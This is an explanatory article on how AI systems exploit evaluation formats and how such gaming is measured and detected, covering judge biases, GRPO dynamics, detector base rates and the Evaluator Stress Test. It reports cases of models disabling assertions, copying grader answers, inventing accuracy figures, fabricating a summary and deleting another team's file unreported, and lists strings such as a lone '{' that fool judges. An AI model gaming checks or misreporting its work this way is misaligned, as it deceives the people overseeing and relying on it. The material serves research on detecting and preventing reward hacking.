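# Detecting and covering the exploitation of evaluation formats by AI systems

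## What it means to exploit an evaluation format

An AI evaluation turns a system's output into a number, which developers use to rank finished systems and to train new ones. In both cases, the number stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a company may want to know whether its chatbot's answers help the people who read them. Asking those people is slow and expensive, so the company has another language model grade the answers. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its coding assistant actually fixed a bug usually checks only whether the program passes a set of automated tests.

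The *proxy score*, written J, is the number a developer uses to train or rank a system. The *true objective*, written H, is what the evaluator wanted to measure, such as human preference or whether a task was actually done. A *judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. A *policy* is the model that a developer is training against a score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries many outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts towards those with high numbers.

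J and H usually rise together, which is why people use J, but sometimes J rises alone. A *format exploit* is a gain in proxy score that comes from the form of the output or of the test rather than from better work. If a change of form turns output x into x′, it is an exploit when J(x′) > J(x) and H(x′) ≤ H(x). "Specification gaming" and "reward hacking" are older, broader terms for this family of behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation still scores it highly. The paper also notes that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation at any time.

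### Free text, fixed answers and code

Suppose a judge gives a correct paragraph on why bridges have expansion joints a 7 out of 10. Someone breaks the same sentences into bullet points under bold headings, and the grade rises to 8, even though the explanation is no better. This happens because many judges favour text formatted in markdown, the simple code behind such headings and bullets.

Style matters less when answers have a fixed form, because a program only compares the answer with a key or checks its format, but models can still exploit these questions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and told them that the grader would award the most points for one particular wrong option. A model that picks that option gets the points for a false answer. In another of their tests, a model had to save its answers to a series of tasks in one file, but the description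 of one task was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, and made up a summary in the required format.

An AI system that writes code can exploit the tests used to grade it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, gives an agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps) a programming problem, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent can write a general solution, but it can also copy the expected answers into its program or edit the script so that every test passes. To help distinguish general solutions from exploits, the benchmark withholds a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, and does not tell the agent that they exist.

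In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a fault that was triggering an assertion, a line of code that halts a program when a condition it checks is false. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models, o4-mini disabled the assertion and submitted the result, which passed the tests with the fault still there.

### Gaps between score and quality that are not gaming

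Poor work can also score high because the grader missed an honest mistake. For example, a model misremembers the date of a treaty, and a judge that does not know the date gives the answer full marks. The score J is too high, but not because of the answer's form, since a plainer wording would have earned the same grade.

Overfitting is different from exploiting an evaluation format. An overfitted model has adapted so closely to its training examples that it does worse on new ones. If benchmark questions slip into the training data, the model may answer those from memory and fail on fresh questions of the same kind. CAISI separates this from the case where an agent finds the solution during the evaluation, for instance on the internet, which can happen even with a benchmark newer than the model. Testing on fresh questions exposes memorised answers, but it doesn't stop a model from gaining points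 with bullet points, because the same judge rewards them on every question. The distinction is less clear in code. A program with hard-coded test answers also fails on fresh tests, and CAISI classes such programs as "test overfitting" while counting them as cheating. The useful difference there is whether the program's author wrote it to fit the checks.

Good presentation can raise both J and H without exploiting the format, as when numbered steps make a recipe easier to cook from. A detector that flags every answer whose grade depends on layout will therefore flag a lot of decent editing. Much of the difficulty of detection comes from this, because telling exploitation from good presentation takes some evidence about H, which was too expensive to measure in the first place.

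### Selection does the work of intent

Researchers often call gaming "strategic", which sounds as if a model must want to deceive someone. It need not. Take a score J = H + B, where B is a bonus for form, and let H and B vary independently from draft to draft, each along a bell curve. An engineer draws a hundred drafts and keeps the one with the highest J. The expected share of that draft's lead over the average that reflects real quality is

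σ²(H) / (σ²(H) + σ²(B)),

where σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, half of the lead is form. If the bonus has three times the variance of quality, three quarters of it is. No draft contains a plan to cheat. Training repeats this selection over and over, and the policy drifts towards whatever earns the bonus.

*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), describes the same pattern in benchmarks and training rewards, where selecting or optimising on a proxy can expose an existing mismatch between the proxy and the target. Comparisons of related models fit this account. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, one model was produced from the other by further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The further-trained model gamed more often in all four pairs,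 by 32% to 170%. Reinforcement learning is the likely cause, but this is not proven, because at least one of the further-trained models also had a second kind of preference training.

Evaluators, too, mostly define cheating without reference to the model's intent. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote CAISI's 2025 account of the problem, say a model cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. They divide the cases into *solution contamination*, where the model gets information that gives the solution away, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. NIST's *Background* to that account judges cases by the evaluator's intent, not by what the model understood. It adds that loopholes effectively penalise models that stick to the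 spirit of the instructions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceit.

Evaluators therefore need to make their intent clear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out by reasoning alone, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of what evaluators record as gaming is probably a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

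### Why most alarms can be false

Four measures describe the two kinds of mistake an exploit detector makes. For example, a detector might give the following results on 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are exploits.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of exploits that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate outputs that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The detector looks good on the first two measures, but about 85% of its flags are on legitimate outputs.

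The cause is the base rate, the share of exploits among all outputs. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p,

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

When p is small, even a low f means that many legitimate outputs are flagged. CAISI's records give realistic values for p. Hamin and Edelman report, as lower bounds, that cheating produced a successful solution in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, the figures were 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for disabling checks. The figure was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a known weakness, but some flooded it until it crashed instead. With the detector from the table, precision would be about 48% at a base rate of 4.8% and about 5% at 0.3%.

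Most detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The models that CAISI used to review transcripts rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of 5 or more, after people had checked the successful ones. A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms and more misses. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all cut-offs as the chance that the detector rates a random exploit above a random legitimate output. Ties count half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The base rate does not affect AUROC, because it compares one exploit with one legitimate output. The detector in the table, treated as a two-valued score, has an AUROC of 0.925, but its precision is 15%.

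### How common gaming is now

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, that could be completed honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. It instead listed the folder, found a file with the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them in two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions, saw that it never opens the trained model it asks for, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

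Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, the rates rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Thaman used fixed rules to detect exploits and checked a sample of the results by hand. Of 50 flagged runs, 3 were flagged wrongly, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. Thaman calls the first result a 6% false-positive rate, but in the terms of the table above it is a precision of 94%. The second result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. Since the rules flagged only 6.5% of runs on average, they could have missed almost as many exploits as they caught. Thaman rightly treats the published rates as lower bounds.

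Those models all date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, covers current ones in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The margins of error are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

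Thaman and Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks and counted different things, so their results do not show that the worst models have gone from 14% to 63%. Thaman's rules flag any reading of the grader's private files, even if the agent also gets the task right. Gray Swan also counts agents that overstep a boundary when there is no scorer to fool. In Faisal's example, an agent clearing space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

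How often AI systems cheat depends as much on the opportunity as on the model. When Thaman closed off some of the shortcuts, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the number of tasks the models completed hardly changed. Seeing others cheat also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

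Reported cheating rates can differ widely even on a single benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes, whereas Hamin and Edelman report 0.3% for Cybench. Part of the difference arises because Hamin and Edelman count all logs, including failures. Counted that way, Kouremetis's figure is about 15%, still about fifty times higher, though Kouremetis also used newer models and a different set-up.

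Attempted and successful exploits also need separate counts. CAISI saw agents repeatedly guess at the secret answers on Cybench, but they never succeeded. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. That figure is little evidence of how often the gaming worked.

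All of these figures depend on someone or something noticing the exploit. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable for this. He plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically record when an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes. Unanticipated exploits can still go uncounted, as can stable exploits, whose score survives the changes a detector makes.

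## Which weaknesses of a judge get exploited

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how strongly judges favour markdown. It used a language model to write 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in prose. Five judges then picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. An unbiased judge should declare a tie every time. Two people also chose between the answers in 30 of the pairs.

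On those 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. The people chose it 57% of the time. GPT-4o, at 53%, was the only judge close to that rate.

The panel was small, with only two people, one of whom was Soumik. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, little better than chance, and the margin of error on their 57% is about 13 percentage points. The gap is too wide to be chance for the Gemini models and probably for Claude, but Llama's 73% is only 22 of 30 pairs and could be chance.

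People like formatting too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) covers a French website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Bold text had the strongest link with votes, at +19.0% after adjustment for other formatting, against +9.1% for headers and +6.6% for lists. Some of that may reflect better content, since the answers differed in more than layout. Still, part of a judge's preference for markdown probably matches what readers want, and only the excess raises J without raising H. Soumik found judges' preference strongest on technical questions, where structure may help. On maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, while on creative writing Claude had no overall preference.

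The judges Soumik tested came out in 2024 and 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer ones for other biases, such as a preference for long answers or fake citations, but not for markdown. The 2026 language models hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. Typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns only a probability for each option, did worse. A typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone.

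All of these results describe only the judge. A judge might give full marks to any answer in Latin, but a policy that never writes in Latin would never receive those marks, so training could not reinforce that behavior and the flaw would go unexploited.

### A judge with flaws that training left alone

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on maths problems, using a small DeepSeek model as a judge to check whether each answer matched a reference solution. The judge accepted answers consisting only of symbols, such as a lone "{", on 23.6% of problems, but the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness.

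They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. On answers that a simpler rule-based check had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. After about 450 rounds of training against the fine-tuned judge, the policy's reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grades for the same answers showed no comparable improvement. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish.

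Some AI judges accept an opening phrase as a correct answer even when nothing follows it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The trained model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most were only openers such as "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted that opener as a correct answer to 67% of the questions in one test set, while Claude 4 accepted it for 0.5% of them.

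Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. That may be right, but it does not explain why a policy ends up exploiting one flaw when a judge has several.

### Multiplying two rates

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern is its *propensity*, p. The judge's *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. (This is the judge's own error rate, not that of an exploit detector.) If the policy writes N answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind is

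exposure = N · p · FPR.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. In 2% of them, it claims that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer but never states the answer, and the judge accepts this 61% of the time. In another 0.5%, it says only that the answer follows from certain theorems, and the judge accepts this 90% of the time. The first pattern is rewarded 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 times per step and the second 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2 times. The first is rewarded more than twice as often, even though the judge is better at rejecting it. Each reward also makes the pattern more common, so an early lead tends to grow.

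An audit of the judge alone would have pointed to the wrong pattern here.

### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers, with a judge's yes or no as the only reward. They watched for 14 kinds of worthless answer, 13 taken from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. These included lone symbols, random characters, fake system notices and unsupported claims of correctness. Their experiment used flaws that the judges already had, whereas the CHERRL training environment plants known biases in a judge.

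The model almost never produced these patterns by itself. Before training, 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the 14. Even a judge that accepted them all would have given out fewer than 0.03 such rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore *seeded* the patterns. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, but replaced some of these with the patterns, each of which made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three versions of the model, so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage. Because the judge was the same, a pattern's false-positive rate stayed fixed while its propensity changed.

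Before each run, they estimated propensity from 4,000 answers and the false-positive rate from 471 problems. Training then lasted 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 other problems twice, and a separate program checked the answers without affecting the reward. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that followed it, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two checks in a row.

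The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each faced all three versions of the model on both hard and easy problems, for a total of 24 runs. Lyu and colleagues held back three more judges to test whether the result would carry over, and these added nine runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs used a model without seeding.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had the highest exposure but not the highest value on either measure alone.

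Exposure has a smaller advantage for predicting whether a pattern will be exploited at all. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, against 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. An auditor can predict exploitation fairly well from the false-positive rate alone, because a policy gains nothing from patterns that the judge rejects. Propensity matters more for predicting which of the accepted patterns will be exploited. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation, with an AUROC of 0.379.

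Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, as one would expect if every pattern needs about the same number of rewards to take hold. On the fitted curve, exploitation begins at about step 87 for an exposure of 3.1. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

These results help explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' experiment, because Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but much easier to fool with two strings. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Starting from the same policies, training with the fine-tuned judge led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while training with the original did so in one. That was the only run with the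 original judge in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92.

Newer judges are not necessarily safe. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, rejected almost every pattern but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems.

### Two patterns at a time

Two things weaken the evidence from the main runs. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. The seeding was also heavy, since the patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples.

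Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs, each from its own starting policy, with only two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
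|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in the four runs with the first two pairs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the two runs with the third pair. With the same judge, for example, the claim of a proof lost when it was rare and won when it was more common.

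The timing predictions were less accurate. Exploitation began within the predicted range in all six runs, but the range was wide, from step 44 to step 153 for the first run in the table. It also consistently began earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. Lyu and colleagues trained only policies for which the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the second highest, so these runs do not test close contests. In four further runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, exposure correctly predicted the winner three times.

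### Why the problems had to be hard

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern became established, even at an exposure of 9.4.

The training method accounts for much of this difference. Lyu and colleagues used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same problem. An answer's *advantage* determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards it, or away from it if the advantage is negative:

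A = (r − q) / s.

Here r is the reward, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The share of the group's answers that the judge accepted is q, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For an accepted answer in a group of eight, this becomes

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts five, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.7. If it accepts all eight, every reward equals the average and no answer has an advantage.

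Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded answer in its group, whereas on an easy problem several correct answers are rewarded too. Lyu and colleagues report that early in training, an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges were no more lenient on the hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the pattern answers on both hard and easy problems.

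A pattern also has to do better than the policy's average answer. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems and about 64% of those to easy ones. Take a pattern that they accept 61% of the time. On hard problems this is three times the average, so training makes the pattern more common. On easy problems it is slightly below average, and training discourages it. Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score,

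p · (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. It named the same winners as exposure and raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because it correctly gave low scores to patterns on easy problems.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises dividing by s for a different reason, which is that it gives questions unequal weight depending on their difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that s measures how much the answers in a group disagree, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Leaving it out would not solve this problem. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems, because subtracting the group average is enough to favour rare successes.

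Their comparison has a confound because the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of two datasets, and they did not repeat the training with problems from a single source.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar but weaker effect in programming. The policy could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. It learned to do this in all runs on a hard set of problems and in 60% of runs on an easier set, where it started about 70 steps later on average.

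Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the order of the problems also matters. Training from easy to hard, a common practice, made exploitation take hold earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers are left to compete with an exploit. More answers per problem also made exploitation take hold earlier, as the exposure formula would predict. But a policy that exploited the tests more often at the outset did not always adopt the exploit sooner, and the learning rate also mattered. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings the same in every run, so their threshold of 1.92 is unlikely to apply to other set-ups.

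Harder tasks can encourage gaming even when a model is no longer being trained. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five finished models puzzles with planted loopholes and varied the difficulty, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most models and puzzles, harder versions led to more cheating. A simple explanation is that honest attempts are less likely to succeed on them. Advantages in training cannot explain the difference, because the same finished model played both versions.

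### Later takeovers and unseeded policies

Exposure predicts the first exploit, but the policy may later switch to another. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs of patterns, the second pattern took hold 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. Once most of a group's answers follow the first pattern, the group average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. In all six runs where a second pattern took hold, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. An auditor who fixes only the flaw with the highest exposure may therefore leave the one that would dominate a longer run.

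A bigger limitation is the seeding. The three runs without it showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so the experiment does not show how these patterns arise naturally. It may still be a fair model of contaminated training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions to a number puzzle, all written by OpenAI's o4-mini and all passing the tests. But 1.2% of them had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests. In later reinforcement learning, several models that had previously solved the puzzles honestly learned to cheat, one in 96% of its final answers. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

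Other policies have found exploits without seeding. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy began to exploit its judge after about 450 rounds, more than any of Lyu and colleagues' runs lasted, and Wong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy also found its loophole unaided. Exposure might have predicted these cases, but nobody has tested it on a policy that came up with its own patterns. An auditor can also measure only known patterns, and a larger policy may discover one that is not on the list. Exact wording matters too, since one string's false-positive rate could differ from the average for its family of patterns by as much as 67 percentage points.

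Markdown probably needs no seeding, since chatbots already use it often. Lyu and colleagues note that propensity and acceptance can rise together when judges favour a format that the policy already tends to use. But their judges only accepted or rejected answers, and their patterns contained no real work. Exposure remains untested for biases that raise the scores of good and bad answers alike, such as a judge adding a point for bullet points.

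## Changing the format while keeping the content

A *perturbation test* looks for exploits by changing an output's form while keeping its content, or the reverse, and measuring how the score changes. For example, if a judge adds a point for bullet points, the point should disappear when the tester turns the bullets back into sentences. Lyu and colleagues had to list worthless patterns in advance and measure how often a judge accepted each one. A perturbation test starts from the policy's own outputs, so it can also examine answers that contain real work but gained a few extra marks through layout.

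*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) develops this idea into the Evaluator Stress Test (EST), which compares how much a score changes when the format changes with how much it changes when the content changes. The researchers run it during training, on outputs from successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy).

### Ten variants and one ratio

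The test starts with an output y and the judge's score for it, J(y). The tester makes five variants with the same content in a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullets, removing headers or changing other markdown. These variants stay within 5% of the original length, so that a judge's taste for long answers does not affect the result. The tester also makes five variants that keep the format and change the text, by paraphrasing it or extracting its key information. The judge then grades all ten, which gives two sensitivities:

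Δ(format) = J(y) − average score of the five format variants

Δ(content) = J(y) − average score of the five content variants

A positive Δ(format) means that the output loses marks when its format changes. EST combines the two into one statistic,

G = Δ(format) / (Δ(format) + Δ(content) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If both sensitivities are positive, G is the share of the total loss that comes from format. EST flags an output when G exceeds a threshold, usually 0.6, which means that the score depends on format more than 1.5 times as strongly as on content. Akter and colleagues chose the threshold on labelled outputs that they had set aside, looking for the best *F1*. This measure combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and it is high only when both are high.

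Suppose two chatbots explain how vaccines work, one in bullet points and one in plain paragraphs, and a judge gives both answers 8.2 out of 10.

| | Bulleted answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Format variants | 6.9, 7.1, 7.0, 6.8, 7.2 | 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 |
| Content variants | 7.9, 7.7, 7.8, 7.6, 8.0 | 7.6, 7.5, 7.7, 7.6, 7.6 |
| Δ(format) | 8.2 − 7.0 = 1.2 | 8.2 − 8.0 = 0.2 |
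| Δ(content) | 8.2 − 7.8 = 0.4 | 8.2 − 7.6 = 0.6 |
| G | 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

EST flags the bulleted answer and passes the plain one, although their scores are the same.

### Checking that the meaning survived

A format variant that accidentally drops a fact deserves a lower grade, but EST would count the loss as an effect of format. Akter and colleagues therefore put every variant through a *validity audit* with two automatic checks. The first uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The similarity between the original and the variant must exceed 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. The second uses a model that estimates the probability that one text implies another. That probability must exceed 0.7 in both directions, because a text can imply a version of itself that omits a fact. For example, "The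 clinic opens on Monday and Tuesday" implies "The clinic opens on Monday", but not the reverse. For summaries, the variant must also share more than 80% of the key names and other entities.

About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed the audits. EST wrongly flagged 18.3% of legitimate outputs when the format variants failed the audits, compared with 6.2% at the normal setting. Akter and colleagues also tried looser and stricter audits.

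| Audit | Similarity above | Implication above | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.75 | 0.60 | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.70 | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.85 | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |

The direction of the trade-off is plausible, since stricter audits remove bad variants but also some that would have exposed an exploit. The exact figures are less reliable. Precision, recall and the false-positive rate together determine the share of outputs that are gaming, and the three rows imply shares of about 28%, 18% and 15%. These should be equal unless each audit left a different set of outputs to test. The paper also reports the same three sets of results for a different comparison, between outputs with low, medium and high audit confidence.

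If only 1% of outputs were gaming, precision at the normal setting would fall to about 11%.

Neither check measures how easy a text is to use. A numbered recipe turned into a single paragraph should pass both, even though it deserves a lower grade. People judged about 87% of a sample of variants equivalent to the originals. In 23 cases, human raters noticed a change of meaning that the audits had missed, and EST's scores for these cases correlated only 0.31 with the human labels.

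Rewriting can also add improvements that a check for changed meaning would miss. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a language model reversed the sentiment of a set of responses and then reversed it back. A reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences as a number) scored the responses before and after. The scores did not return to their original distribution, as they would have if only the sentiment had changed, because the rewriting also changed things like typos and grammar.

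Reber and colleagues propose rewriting each answer twice and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a judge gives 7.0 to a bulleted answer with typos. A language model turns it into prose, which lowers the score by 1.0, and also corrects the typos, which raises it by 0.5. The new score is 6.5, so the bullets seem to add only 0.5. The model then restores the bullets, and this version, still without the typos, scores 7.5. The two rewrites differ by 1.0, which is the actual effect of the bullets.

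EST compares the original with a single rewrite, so it has this problem whenever a language model writes the variants. Rewriting twice does not fully solve it. That method assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, but turning bullets into prose may add connecting words that the reverse step removes. The errors also cancel only on average over many responses, while EST is used to judge individual outputs.

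### When the ratio misleads

Akter and colleagues define content sensitivity as the change in score when the quality of the content changes. But their content variants are mostly paraphrases, which have to pass the same audit of meaning as the format variants. A good paraphrase is as good as the original, so a good judge should give both the same score. Δ(content) would then be about zero, and G would be close to 1 for any positive Δ(format), however small. For example, an answer would be flagged if it lost 0.1 points when its headers were removed and none when it was paraphrased.

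Extracting the key information does change the content, but a text that omits details does not imply the full original, so the audit should reject many of these variants. A better comparison would use deliberately worse variants, such as ones with a key fact removed or an error added. A good judge would mark these down heavily, so a small format bonus would no longer dominate the ratio. Akter and colleagues' results suggest that the paraphrases contribute little. Removing the paraphrases lowered the detection system's F1 from 0.734 to 0.717, while removing the format variants lowered it to 0.696.

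Negative sensitivities cause a different problem. In one of the paper's examples, a repetitive answer full of bullets and headers got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but 5.1 from people. Its format sensitivity was +0.31 and its content sensitivity was −0.12, which means that the judge preferred the paraphrases. This gives

G = 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12) ≈ 1.6,

although Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1. That is true only when neither sensitivity is negative.

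EST still flags this answer because 1.6 is above the threshold. But if the format sensitivity had been +0.10, the denominator would have been −0.02 and G −5. EST would then have passed the answer, even though its format, not its wording, was still raising its score.

EST can also flag outputs that do not exploit the format. Akter and colleagues report that on summarisation, adding bullets and headers raised scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. They take this as a sign of exploitation. But by their definition the sensitivities are −0.23 and +0.08, because the original scored lower than its reformatted variants. An output with these values has a G of about 1.5, so EST would flag it even though its layout lowers its score. The result shows that the judge rewards bullets and headers, but not that the policy has taken advantage of this.

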